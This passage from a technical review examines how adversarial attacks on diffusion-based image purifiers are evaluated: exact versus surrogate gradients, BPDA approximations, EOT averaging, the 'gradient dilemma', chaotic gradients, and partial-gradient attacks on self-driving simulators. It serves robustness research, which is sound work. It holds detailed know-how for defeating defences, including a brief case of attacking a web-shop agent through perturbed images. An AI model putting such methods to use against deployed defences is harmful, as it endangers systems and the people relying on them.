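The fall from 62.11% to 48.05% is between two attacks that were both meant to use the exact gradient. Kassis and colleagues attribute it to faults in Liu and colleagues' checkpointing code, but they also averaged 128 EOT samples, far more than usual. In a better-matched comparison, they repeated a stricter test by Liu and colleagues with 20 iterations and 10 EOT samples, counting an image as broken if any of 20 final runs failed. Accuracy was 30.86%, compared with the 56.25% that Liu and colleagues had reported. This gap of 25 points is too large to come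 from the choice of test images, so the second comparison is better evidence that the code mattered.

Earlier checkpointing code did not always produce a weak attack. In 2024, *ADBM* reported 45.83% for DiffPure, using its own checkpointed gradients and PGD with many EOT samples. Kassis and colleagues later obtained a slightly higher 48.05% in only 10 iterations. *ADBM* ran DiffPure with a discrete sampler that needs no differential-equation solver, so the rounding fault in the solver library could not affect its result.

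On WideResNet-28-10, DiffPure thus scores roughly 42% to 48% under attacks that use exact gradients and 47% to 51% under attacks that use surrogates. These ranges apply when the attack averages enough samples and the score comes from one run or an average of several. With 256 to 512 test images, each figure has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so small differences mean little.

### GDMP and MimicDiffusion

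GDMP's original evaluation used perturbations made against the classifier without the purifier, and reported 90.06% robust accuracy. Lee and Kim measured 75.59% with BPDA gradients and 24.06% with gradients from a surrogate process. The choice of gradient accounts for essentially all of the 51.5-point difference between their two results, because both tests used PGD with EOT and the same scoring.

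With exact gradients, Kassis and colleagues lowered GDMP's one-run accuracy to 19.53%. They credit the improvement over the surrogate largely to the guidance derivatives, which they say all earlier attacks omitted. If so, omitting these derivatives weakened the surrogate attack by only about 5 percentage points, even though the same omission can make GDMP's gradient thousands of times too long. The path through the starting state apparently gave the attack a usable direction.

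The gap was larger in the matched comparison with Liu and colleagues, where accuracy fell from 40.97% to 10.55%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the guidance, because the test counts an input as a failure if any of 20 runs fails, and Liu and colleagues' code may have had other faults.

MimicDiffusion reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues found 25.78% by majority vote over 128 runs, and 2.73% when a single failure among those runs counted as a successful attack. The 23-point difference between their two figures comes only from the scoring rule.

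Scoring cannot explain the first 67 points, because a majority vote normally makes an attack harder. On GDMP, a comparable attack left 8.59% robust accuracy when one run decided the outcome and 32.81% with a majority vote over 128 runs. The missing guidance derivatives are the obvious cause, since the original attack had no correct gradient without them. But the new attack also used 128 EOT samples, so some of the 67 points may come from the extra samples. Kassis and colleagues did not report a test that repaired only the derivatives.

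The corrections reversed the ranking of the three purifiers. Their creators reported about 92% for MimicDiffusion, 90% for GDMP and 71% for DiffPure. With corrected gradients and a majority vote over 128 runs on the larger classifier WideResNet-70-16, the figures are 27.73%, 32.81% and 47.72%, respectively. DiffPure probably looked weakest at first because only its creators both tried to differentiate through the whole purifier in their attack and had a way to do so.

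### DiffAttack and DiffHammer with corrected gradients

In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues proposed an attack that concentrates on the purification runs that seem easiest to break. They tested it with WideResNet-70-16 and purified each image 10 times at every attack iteration. Their worst-case score counts an image as broken if any run fails.

Worst-case scoring lowers accuracy even without an attack. On clean images, DiffPure's accuracy was 90.98% averaged over runs and 76.56% in the worst case. Under the same PGD attack, the two scores were 52.73% and 31.05%. The gap between a worst-case score and DiffPure's original 70.64% therefore can't be attributed to a better gradient alone.

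Kassis and colleagues reran DiffAttack and DiffHammer with corrected gradients and the same worst-case rule. They also scored each attack by majority vote.

| Purifier | Attack | Earlier gradients, worst case | Corrected gradients, worst case | Corrected gradients, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Standard | 31.05% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.79% | 15.63% | 39.45% |
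| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.66% | 10.16% | 38.28% |
| GDMP | Standard | 36.91% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.70% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.54% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

The earlier figures for the standard attack come from the paper by Wang and colleagues. Kassis and colleagues' table swaps these two figures. The earlier tests used PGD as the standard attack and the later ones used AutoAttack, so those rows do not show the effect of the gradient alone.

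The rows for DiffAttack and DiffHammer are closer to a like-for-like comparison, because the attack and the scoring rule stayed the same. With corrected gradients, accuracy on DiffPure fell by 18 points under DiffAttack and 12.5 under DiffHammer. On GDMP it fell by 34 and 20 points. The two groups used different test images, and the earlier attacks ran for 150 iterations while the corrected ones ran for 100, which should have favoured the earlier attacks. To save time, DiffHammer also differentiated through only one of its 10 runs per iteration. According to Wang and colleagues, this shortcut changed the worst-case score by about 1 point, so it explains little of the difference.

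Worst-case scores hide much of the difference between a good gradient and a poor one. On DiffPure, BPDA left 32.81% robust accuracy in the worst case, only 16 points more than the exact gradient did. Under a majority vote it left 72.27%, which was 33 points more. The attack stops at the first iteration in which the defense fails in any of its 10 runs. Over 100 iterations it therefore gets up to 1,000 chances, so a poor gradient can succeed by luck, which is much less likely under a majority vote.

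Kassis and colleagues also developed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. It left DiffPure at about 3% and GDMP below 1%, even with a majority vote over 128 runs. But the attack limits its perturbations by a measure of visual similarity rather than by the 8/255 bound, so these results don't show how much a better gradient achieves within that bound.

### DiffBreak's theorem

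Kassis and colleagues argue that extra techniques such as DiffAttack's second loss are unnecessary because an exact gradient already steers the denoiser. Let $z_r(x)$ be the purified image when the purifier draws the random numbers $r$, and let $e(z)$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to wrong classes for the image $z$. The attacker wants to raise the average

$$Q(x) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[e(z_r(x))\big] = \int e(z)\,p(z \mid x)\,dz$$

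where $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability of each purified image. (The original proof uses the probability of the whole sequence of denoising states, but the argument is the same.) Differentiating the integral gives

$$\nabla_x Q = \int e(z)\,\nabla_x\, p(z \mid x)\,dz$$

The classifier's judgement of a given purified image, $e(z)$, does not depend on the input, so the attacker can raise $Q$ only by changing how often the purifier produces each image. If the functions are smooth enough, the same gradient also equals

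$$\nabla_x Q = \mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x\, e(z_r(x))\big]$$

which is the average that EOT estimates. A standard attack with exact gradients and enough samples therefore follows the steepest upward direction of $Q$. Kassis and colleagues conclude that it turns the purifier into a generator of adversarial images.

The two formulas are correct, but they don't establish that the attack targets the denoiser rather than the classifier. They hold for any smooth random system in front of a classifier, including one that only adds noise to the image. That system has no denoiser to steer, so only the classifier can fail. The second formula also contains the classifier's own gradient, since by the chain rule each term is $\nabla e(z_r)$ multiplied by $\partial z_r/\partial x$. The conclusion therefore describes only one of two equal expressions. Kassis and colleagues also write the denoiser's weights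 as depending on the input, but an attack changes only the input, not the weights.

The theorem also does not establish how far $Q$ can rise within the perturbation limit. It would hold even for a purifier that always returns the same image, where the gradient is zero and every attack fails. The evidence that exact gradients can steer DiffPure comes from the experiments, which show partial success. With a majority vote over 128 runs, 47.72% of images survived the attack.

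### The gradient dilemma

Wang and colleagues explain weak attacks differently. EOT works well if the same perturbation fools most purification runs. They assume that this is often not the case, and that averaging gradients over runs with different weaknesses produces a direction that works against none of them. They call this a gradient dilemma.

Suppose half of the runs have the loss $-(d-1)^2$ and the other half $-(d+1)^2$, so their best perturbations are $d = 1$ and $d = -1$. The average loss is $-d^2 - 1$, which is highest at $d = 0$. If a run fails only when $d$ is within 0.5 of its best value, an attack that maximizes the average loss breaks no runs, even though choosing $d = 1$ or $d = -1$ would break half of them.

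Wang and colleagues prove a general version for two groups of runs, $A$ and $B$, with losses $L_A$ and $L_B$ that curve downwards by at least $m_A$ and $m_B$. An attack on the average does worse than an attack on one group if the best perturbations $d_A$ and $d_B$ satisfy

$$\lVert d_A - d_B\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{8\,\max\{P(A)\,L_A(d_A),\; P(B)\,L_B(d_B)\}}{\min\{P(A)\,m_A,\; P(B)\,m_B\}}$$

where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the shares of runs in each group. DiffHammer tries to avoid the problem by estimating which runs share a weakness and giving their gradients more weight.

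DiffBreak's theorem does not contradict this division into groups, although Kassis and colleagues say it does. The theorem shows that EOT estimates the correct gradient of the average error, while the gradient dilemma arises when following that gradient leads to a poor solution. In the example with two halves, every gradient is exact and the attack still ends at $d = 0$.

The choice between the two accounts therefore depends on experiments. Under a majority vote, DiffHammer with corrected gradients broke 3 more images out of 256 than the standard attack when the defense was DiffPure, and 22 fewer when it was GDMP. Kassis and colleagues take this as evidence against the dilemma. But in the worst-case score on DiffPure, DiffHammer broke 18 more images than the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute worst-case differences of this size to random variation, but this one is more than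 two standard errors even if the two results are treated as independent.

The worst-case score is also where DiffHammer should have an advantage, because breaking one group of runs is enough. In a majority vote, concentrating on one group helps only if that group contains more than half of the runs. The DiffPure results fit this pattern. On GDMP, DiffHammer showed no worst-case advantage, but all three attacks brought accuracy below 8%, which left little room for one.

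The direct evidence for the dilemma also has a weakness. Wang and colleagues found that gradients from the two groups of runs pointed in different directions, and that 33% to 46% of images failed in only some of 10 runs. Mixed results are normal for any random defence and don't show that the gradients conflict. Wang and colleagues' code also combined two step sizes when computing gradients, which may have caused some of the difference in direction. Repeating the measurements with exact gradients would test this, but Kassis and colleagues compared only the attacks' success rates. Corrected gradients clearly explain more of DiffPure's and GDMP's lost robustness than DiffHammer's selection of runs does, but a smaller dilemma could remain.

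### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

Lee and Kim recommended PGD with EOT, differentiating directly through the full purifier and using the surrogate only when memory runs out. Checkpointing has since made the surrogate unnecessary for many purifiers. Among newer attacks, those in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) and those by Du and colleagues use exact gradients through the denoising steps, but *Sample-Specific Noise Injection* (2025) still relies on a surrogate.

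A paper's citations do not show which gradient it used. *NADD* (2026), a defence that amplifies the noise during purification, cites Lee and Kim's study, but a paper can follow that study's advice with either an exact gradient or a surrogate. Readers have to compare the number of steps in the backward pass with the number the defence runs.

Surrogates probably remain in use partly because they save time. One experiment on DiffPure took Du and colleagues nine days on a workstation with three small graphics processors. Kassis and colleagues argue that a faster gradient has no practical value because attackers can prepare their images in advance. That is true for an attacker with one target, but an evaluator may have to compare several defences and settings before a deadline.

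For DiffPure, a well-built surrogate has given results at most about 8 points weaker than those from the exact gradient, so the broad conclusion still holds if the surrogate gives a figure of 50%. We can't assume a similar limit for MimicDiffusion, because code that omits the guidance derivatives fails whether it uses the full number of steps or a shorter copy.

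## Approximating steps that cannot be differentiated

Checkpointing does not help when a step, such as the rounding in JPEG compression, has no usable derivative. An evaluator can still attack such a pipeline with gradients by using BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018.

Evaluators also use BPDA on differentiable steps to save time and memory. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, for example, treats a whole diffusion purifier as the identity. Most of the misleading results below come from this second use.

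### A rounding step

Suppose one step of a pipeline rounds a pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.1, and later steps turn the rounded value $s$ into the loss $(s-0.2)^2$. The pixel starts at 0.52, and the attacker may move it by up to 0.08. It rounds to 0.5, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $s$ is $2(0.5-0.2) = 0.6$. A tiny change to the pixel leaves the rounded value at 0.5, so the derivative of the rounding is zero. The gradient with respect to the pixel is therefore $0.6 \times 0 = 0$, and PGD never moves the pixel.

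BPDA still rounds in the forward pass but uses another function's derivative in the backward pass. If that function is the identity, its derivative is 1 and the gradient becomes 0.6. The table shows PGD with a step size of 0.02.

| Iteration | Pixel | Rounded value | Loss | Exact gradient | BPDA gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.6 |
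| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.8 |

The loss stays flat for one iteration and then jumps, so an evaluator who stops at the first stall would miss the attack. The identity works as an approximation because the rounded value rises by 0.1 for every 0.1 of input, so its average slope is 1 even though its slope is 0 at almost every point. If the limit were 0.02 instead of 0.08, every allowed pixel value would round to 0.5, and the attack's failure would reflect real robustness.

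The forward pass has to use the real step. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both passes, the attack became many times weaker on one defence and completely ineffective on another. They also found that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack that uses exact gradients, because each update is slightly wrong.

### When the identity is a fair approximation

Using the identity amounts to assuming that a perturbation passes through the step unchanged. Suppose a step $f$ never changes any pixel value by more than $\eta$. Then, for every pixel,

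$$\big|\,[f(x+d) - f(x)] - d\,\big| \le 2\eta$$

A change larger than $2\eta$ therefore always moves the step's output in the correct direction, however jagged the step is, but a smaller change may not. In the rounding example, $\eta$ is 0.05, so only changes above 0.1 are certain to move the output, although a change of 0.04 was enough from a starting value of 0.52.

The identity is a fair approximation if the step changes its input much less than the perturbation does. A successful purifier can't meet this condition, because removing a perturbation means changing the input about as much as the attacker did.

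BPDA can still help when the condition fails. One defence that Croce and colleagues tested can change each pixel by up to 8/255, the same limit as the attacker's. With this defence, one classifier kept 65.9% accuracy against perturbations made without considering the defence. BPDA lowered this to 61.1%, slightly below the classifier's 63.0% without the defence.

Errors also build up over many steps. If each step shrinks a perturbation by 10% in one direction and leaves it unchanged in another, treating a single step as the identity is nearly right. After 40 steps, only 1.5% remains in the shrinking direction, so the identity overstates that direction's influence by a factor of about 68. These directions usually mix many pixels, so the error can change the gradient signs that PGD uses.

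### Three defences from the 2022 re-evaluation

For three of the nine test-time defences that Croce and colleagues re-evaluated, the results depended heavily on what the approximation left out. The tests used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where the limit was 2/255.

| Defence | Earlier attack | Robust accuracy | Gradient in the new attack | Robust accuracy |
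|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop control | PGD on the classifier alone | 34.5% | Final pass only | 5.6% |
| Self-supervised purifier | One gradient step on the classifier alone | 51.02% | Average over intermediate images | 3.7% |
| Score-based purifier | PGD with identity BPDA and EOT | 69.71% | Direct, with 200 EOT samples | 33.7% |

**Closed-loop control** adds corrections to the outputs of a classifier's layers. For each image, it adjusts the corrections by a few rounds of gradient descent so that the layer outputs fit patterns learned from training images. It then runs the classifier once more with the final corrections, $u^*$. The defence's creators argued that differentiating through this optimisation was too difficult. Croce and colleagues treated $u^*$ as a constant and differentiated only the final pass. The full gradient is

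$$\frac{dL}{dx} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial u^*}\,\frac{du^*}{dx}$$

and their attack keeps only the first term, like a one-step window. The same 20-step PGD then left 9.5% accuracy instead of 34.5%, and a stronger version of PGD with 100 iterations lowered it to 5.6%. Most of the fall therefore came from attacking the defended classifier with this partial gradient. (The 34.5% is Croce and colleagues' own reproduction, since no trained models were available. The original paper reported 50%.)

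The partial gradient was enough because the image enters the final pass directly. The omitted term probably opposes the direct one, since the corrections are meant to counteract the perturbation, but it was evidently too weak to stop the attack.

The score-based purifier adds noise to the image, then makes ten updates with a score network, which estimates how to change an image to make it more probable. It repeats this ten times and averages the classifier's outputs. Its creators treated the entire purifier as the identity in the backward pass. Croce and colleagues pointed out that the updates are ordinary forward passes through a network, so BPDA was unnecessary. When they differentiated through the updates directly, accuracy fell by 36 points, to less than half the reported figure. They also averaged 200 EOT samples, which may explain some of the drop, since they did not run the identity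 attack with the same number.

Here the image reaches the classifier only through the purifier. The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the perturbation limit. The purifier therefore has to remove random changes much larger than the attacker's, and the classifier's gradient alone doesn't show which changes will survive. The derivatives of the score network contain that information, but the identity approximation discards them.

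Even in the direct attack, Croce and colleagues ignored the derivative of the rule that sets the size of each update, and they found that including it brought no improvement. Whether such an omission weakens an attack depends on whether the remaining gradient contains a route that carries most of the perturbation's effect.

**The self-supervised purifier** changes the image over five steps so that the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered copies of it. It does this with eleven different limits on the size of the change and keeps the result with the lowest loss on this task. For this defence, Croce and colleagues computed the classifier's gradient at the intermediate images $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ and averaged:

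$$g_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \nabla_s L(s)\Big|_{s=s_t}$$

They applied this average to the input as if each intermediate image were the input. This attack still uses the identity approximation, but it maximises the average loss over the purifier's states instead of the final loss alone. A perturbation that fools the classifier at every stage works wherever the purifier stops. The purifier has also changed the early states less, so the identity is more accurate for them. The short-horizon experiments showed that replacing the final loss with an earlier one can mislead an attack. Here, however, the average includes the final image, and the evaluators scored the complete defence.

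The fall from 51.02% to 3.7% overstates the evidence for averaging. The earlier attack took one step and left out the purifier, and the new one ran for 1,000 iterations against the whole defence. Croce and colleagues give no result for the identity at the final image alone, so we can't tell how much the averaging added.

### Filters, compression and diffusion purifiers

In July 2026, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* offered an explanation for BPDA's mixed results by comparing how purifiers alter a clean image. Blurring filters and JPEG barely change the image, so the identity function approximates them fairly well, whereas diffusion purifiers make stronger, structured changes. The comparison is visual, with no measured distances.

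The paper also measures attack success on 500 images, with perturbations limited to 4/255. The researchers optimised the perturbations against a short diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested them on eight other purifiers. One attack used the short purifier's actual derivative and the other replaced it with the identity. Both ran for 40 iterations with 5 EOT samples.

| Purifier tested | PGD on the classifier alone | Identity | Actual derivative |
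|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8% | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| JPEG | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 22.6% | 69.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 48.6% | 80.8% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

The actual derivative gave higher success than the identity on every purifier, by 14 to 28 points on the filters and JPEG and by 42 to 48 on DiffPure, ContrastDiff and DCDefense. It took 2.3 minutes per image, compared with 2.2 for the identity.

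These figures are good evidence that the identity is a poor substitute for a diffusion purifier. They don't show whether it is a good substitute for a filter, because in every row the identity replaced the derivative of the same short diffusion purifier. The rows differ in how easily perturbations transfer from that purifier to the one tested. Filters and JPEG are also weaker defences, as the column for PGD on the classifier alone shows.

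SSNI and MimicDiffusion do not fit a simple split between diffusion and other methods. SSNI chooses how much noise to add to each image, and may add too little. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested it on attacked web pages and found that its average noise level was about 5% of the full diffusion process, while a stronger purifier used 20% or more. With so little noise, the image stays closer to the input, which would make the identity a more accurate approximation.

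*Keep It Real* tests this more directly, because its attacks approximate each defence itself. It protects an ImageNet classifier with JPEG or one of several neural networks trained to compress images. The table gives robust accuracy at 4/255 after 10 iterations. For JPEG, the direct gradient comes from a smooth version of the compression.

| Compression | Attack ignores it | Identity | Fitted network | Direct gradient |
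|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 65.68% | 18.70% | 5.19% | 8.72% |
| ELIC | 58.79% | 40.00% | 17.98% | 16.43% |
| HiFiC | 59.52% | 44.65% | 24.04% | 11.83% |
| CRDR, high realism | 59.80% | 56.36% | 47.62% | 35.88% |

The identity approximation lowers accuracy by 47 points more than ignoring the compression does on JPEG, but by only 3 points more on CRDR. CRDR fills in lost detail with plausible invented texture, so its output probably differs more from the input in ways the identity can't represent. An evaluator who tried only the identity would wrongly conclude that CRDR protects almost as well against an informed attacker as against an uninformed one, because attacks that use the direct gradient lower its accuracy further.

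Ten iterations are few for an attack, especially one that uses BPDA. With the direct gradient, CRDR's accuracy fell from 36.10% to 19.22% on a smaller set of images when the attack ran for 400 iterations. The identity approximation might also do better in a longer attack.

### Fitting a closer approximation

The fitted network in that table is a U-Net, a standard network for turning one image into another. The researchers trained it to reproduce each compressor's output and used its derivative in the backward pass. The U-Net beat the identity by 9 to 22 points on all four compressors, and on JPEG it also beat the hand-made smooth version.

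The structure of a step sometimes suggests a good approximation, so none has to be trained. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, where the $k$-th entry is 1 if the value exceeds $k/l$ and $l$ is the number of levels. The identity function can't approximate this step because the encoding turns one number into many. Athalye and colleagues instead replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp, $\min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$, and used the ramp's derivative. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation limit of about 8/255, where an earlier attack designed for the encoding had left it at 50%.

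A close approximation is harder to train for diffusion purifiers. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) says a truly effective substitute is hard to find. A shorter copy of the denoising process needs no training because it uses the purifier's own network. *NADD* calls this the most precise approximation technique. GDMP's measured accuracy fell by 51.5 points when evaluators used such a copy instead of BPDA.

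A network that reproduces a step's outputs may still have the wrong derivatives, because training compares only the outputs. A low training error therefore doesn't show that the approximation is good. It is better to test whether the network produces stronger attacks on the real pipeline than the identity function does.

### A 2026 defence tested with the identity

Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, propose a purifier that searches near the received image for one that a score network can reconstruct well after noise is added. The purifier makes 232 updates and fixes its random numbers in advance, so the same input always gives the same output. They report 69.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under 20 steps of PGD with identity BPDA. They use BPDA because clipping, projection and iterative optimisation make the purifier "not readily differentiable". They acknowledge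 that the gradient is approximate and rely on a sufficient number of attack steps to compensate.

The reason they give is more a practical difficulty than a missing derivative. Clipping has a derivative of 1 inside the allowed range and 0 outside it, and projection onto a ball is also differentiable almost everywhere. The updates use gradients of the score network, so an exact attack would need second derivatives. But Du and colleagues used checkpointing to handle 1,500 steps, well above the 232 here, on a purifier that also needs second derivatives.

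More attack steps can't correct a gradient that is consistently wrong. With 200 steps on 1,000 images, accuracy was 67.9%, hardly lower than with 20 steps on the full test set. The identity attack was probably near its limit, but this result doesn't show how low an exact gradient would push accuracy.

Another result suggests that the identity may be a poor approximation here. The purifier can move the image only within a set radius, measured as Euclidean distance across all 3,072 values. When Hoang and colleagues raised this radius from 2 to 2.5 and then 3, robust accuracy rose from 48.17% to 63.35% and then 69.08%. The attacker can move the image by at most about 1.74, so the purifier can move it farther at all three settings. A larger radius may allow better purification, but it also lets the purifier depart further from the identity, and this test can't separate the two effects.

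The comparison with other purifiers is also uneven. Hoang and colleagues compare their 69.08% with 39.16% for the best version of a diffusion purifier that Liu and colleagues tested, and they label both attacks as BPDA. But Liu and colleagues meant to use exact gradients, so the diffusion purifier probably faced a stronger attack.

Saving compute is still a common reason for choosing the identity. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (October 2026) used BPDA with EOT on a diffusion purifier for audio because backpropagating through denoising takes a lot of compute. Given how the identity performs on image purifiers, accuracy figures from such a test are probably too high.

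### An order of choice

No study has compared all the options on one pipeline, so the following order is a judgement based on the results above.

1. **Differentiate directly** wherever a derivative exists, and approximate only the steps that lack one. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, an agent protected by JPEG was right on 40.0% of 60 web-shop pages when the attacker did not know which defence it used, even though the researchers had designed some of the perturbations to survive compression in general. Adding attacks optimised through the JPEG step itself, with BPDA for that step, lowered this to 8.3%. The exception is a direct gradient that exists but is useless. In *Keep It Real*, the compressor Hyperprior kept 78.84% accuracy under its direct gradient and 0.98% under a fitted network's.
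2. **Use intermediate states** if the procedure is too long or unstable to differentiate and the classifier can process its states. This needs no training, only extra gradients of the classifier. If the final pass takes the input directly, as in closed-loop control, its gradient alone may be enough.
3. **Fit a closer approximation** if the step changes its input substantially, or if its output has a different form from its input. This takes more work than averaging over states, but it can represent what the step does to a perturbation.
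4. **Use the identity** for steps that barely change their input, or as a quick first attempt.

Croce and colleagues recommend trying several approximations when direct gradients fail. Some steps, such as an agent's tool calls or the sampling of text, have no similar smooth function and may require a search without gradients.

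## When a partial gradient makes the stronger attack

Computing the full gradient can weaken an attack. The extra computation leaves time for fewer iterations, and in some pipelines the gradient terms from early steps are so large and erratic that they outweigh the useful ones.

### Exploding gradients and chaos

The backward signal at an early step is a product of derivatives, one for each later step. If each factor shrinks the signal by 10%, about 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps. If each enlarges it by 10%, it grows almost 14,000-fold. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) relate this growth to the eigenvalues of each step's derivative matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors in certain directions. When the largest eigenvalue is typically above 1, the product tends to grow exponentially.

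This is a rule of thumb, because matrices that differ from step to step can together amplify a signal even if repeating any one of them would not. The matrices $\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ and $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$ have only zero eigenvalues, yet alternating them can multiply a signal by 4 every two steps. Measuring the backward signal directly is safer.

A sign-based attack still works when the gradient only grows or fades, because the signs are unchanged until the numbers become too small to store, below about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in 16-bit arithmetic. In the one-number pipeline with $a = 1.25$, the signal grows but the gradient is the same everywhere, so PGD works. But in a chaotic pipeline, tiny changes in an early state lead to very different final states, so the gradient at one perturbation is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away.

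Suppose a pipeline draws a random angle $r$, adds the perturbation $d$, and doubles the angle at each of $T$ steps, wrapping around after a full circle. The perturbation also acts directly at the last step, and the loss is

$$L = d + 0.1\,\sin\!\big(2^T(r+d)\big)$$

Averaged over $r$, the loss is simply $d$, so the average gradient is 1 and the attacker should raise $d$. But the exact gradient of a single run is

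$$1 + 0.1 \cdot 2^T\cos\!\big(2^T(r+d)\big)$$

The second term has mean zero and variance $0.005 \cdot 4^T$, which quadruples with every step. The last column of the table gives the number of runs an attacker must average for the mean to be two standard errors from zero.

| Steps | Standard deviation of the gradient | Runs with the wrong sign | Runs to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 | 0% | 2 |
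| 5 | 2.3 | 40% | 21 |
| 10 | 72 | 49.7% | 21,000 |
| 20 | 74,000 | 50.0% | 22 billion |

EOT is therefore impractical at 20 steps. Keeping only the sign of each run's gradient before averaging is worse, since even 10 steps would then need about 100,000 runs. A one-step window keeps only the direct term and returns exactly 1 every time. At 10 steps, it is measured as losing about 100% of the gradient in a typical run, because the measure counts the erratic terms as if they were useful.

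### Exact gradients that failed in training

Metz and colleagues found the same pattern in a physics simulator where a neural network controls a four-legged robot. The loss was smooth when averaged over random seeds, but the variance of its gradient grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. The gradients stopped exploding when they shrank the network's initial weights to 1% of their size, so the same simulator can be stable or chaotic depending on what controls the robot.

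The researchers then tried to train the robot to walk by differentiating through 400 steps. The exact gradient failed despite an extensive search over training settings, and clipping gradients to a maximum size also failed. Cutting the backward pass at regular intervals worked, but only for a narrow range of segment lengths. With shorter segments, the robot typically learned to lunge forward and stay on its feet, and with longer ones it learned nothing useful. Even the best truncated gradient did worse than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that does not differentiate through the simulator.

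A long pipeline is not necessarily chaotic. Exact gradients through DiffPure's 100 steps produced stronger attacks than the adjoint method or the surrogate did. To check a particular pipeline, an evaluator can compute the full gradient at two perturbations one PGD step apart, using the same random numbers. If nearly half the signs differ, the gradient is useless at that step size.

### A driving test with a fixed time limit

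*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz et al., 2022) compares a partial and a full gradient in attacks on a self-driving system. The attacker controls the steering and acceleration of nearby vehicles and tries to make the tested car collide with one of them. Each run lasts 20 simulated seconds and has 80 steps, with two controls per step, so the attack adjusts 160 numbers per vehicle. The test is closed-loop, meaning that the tested car sees and reacts to the other vehicles at every step.

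The attack minimises the average distance between the tested car and the nearest attacking vehicle, with penalties for leaving the road and for collisions among the attackers. A change in an attacker's steering affects this distance along two paths:

- The *direct path* runs through the motion of the attacking vehicle, which a simple formula for a car's movement describes.
- The *indirect path* runs through the tested car's reaction. The attacker's new position changes the rendered view, the driving policy chooses different actions, and the tested car ends up somewhere else.

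KING, the attack the paper is named after, uses only the direct path. Its gradient still covers all 80 steps, and the forward pass still includes the tested car's reactions. KING omits one route through every step, whereas a short window would omit the early steps entirely.

The main experiment used 80 routes in the CARLA driving simulator, each run with one, two and four attacking vehicles. The driving policy received a map-like view from above, which made both paths differentiable. Every method had 180 seconds per route on one GPU. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each method found a valid collision. CMA-ES is an evolutionary search that uses no gradients.

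| Method | 1 vehicle | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | Overall | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 86.25% | 82.50% | 78.75% | 82.50% | 1.90 |
| Both paths | 78.75% | 72.50% | 76.25% | 75.83% | 3.27 |
| CMA-ES | 67.50% | 75.00% | 62.50% | 68.33% | 1.40 |
| Random search | 62.50% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 66.67% | 1.38 |

The comparison is at equal compute. In 180 seconds, the attack runs about 95 iterations with the direct path alone and 55 with both paths. Hanselmann and colleagues attribute the difference in success to this overhead. They do not compare the two gradients after the same number of iterations, so the full gradient might catch up if it had about 310 seconds, enough time for 95 iterations.

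The timing results suggest that speed may not be the whole explanation. Finding collisions in half of the scenarios took 7.8 seconds with the direct path alone and 16.1 seconds with both paths. Given the time per iteration, that is about four iterations for the direct path and five for both, so the extra terms brought no visible benefit early in the search. The final gap is also modest. It is 16 of 240 scenarios overall, which is slightly under two standard errors if the results are treated as independent, and only two scenarios with four vehicles.

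Hanselmann and colleagues expect the indirect path to matter more as driving policies become more robust. This is plausible because, if the tested car hardly reacts, its route is nearly fixed and the direct path contains almost the whole gradient. A car that brakes or swerves also changes the distance, and the direct path does not include that reaction. KING can adjust for it only in the next iteration, after the forward pass has shown what the car did. The direct path works here for much the same reason that the final-pass gradient worked against the closed-loop control defence.

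The partial gradient also works where no full gradient exists. Hanselmann and colleagues attacked TransFuser, a policy that uses images and laser scans from CARLA's non-differentiable renderer, and found collisions in at least 80% of scenarios with four vehicles. But for both policies, a rule-based expert driver could not find a safe way out of around 20% of scenarios. Counting collisions in those scenarios as policy failures would overstate how vulnerable the policies are.

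### Biased steering and later driving attacks

*ReGentS* (Yin, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) applied KING to recordings of real traffic with up to 32 vehicles and found that KING's gradients often steered attackers badly. Let $\theta$ be the direction from the tested car to an attacker, and $\varphi$ the attacker's heading, both measured from the tested car's heading. A small increase in $\varphi$ changes the distance between the two vehicles in proportion to $\sin(\theta - \varphi)$.

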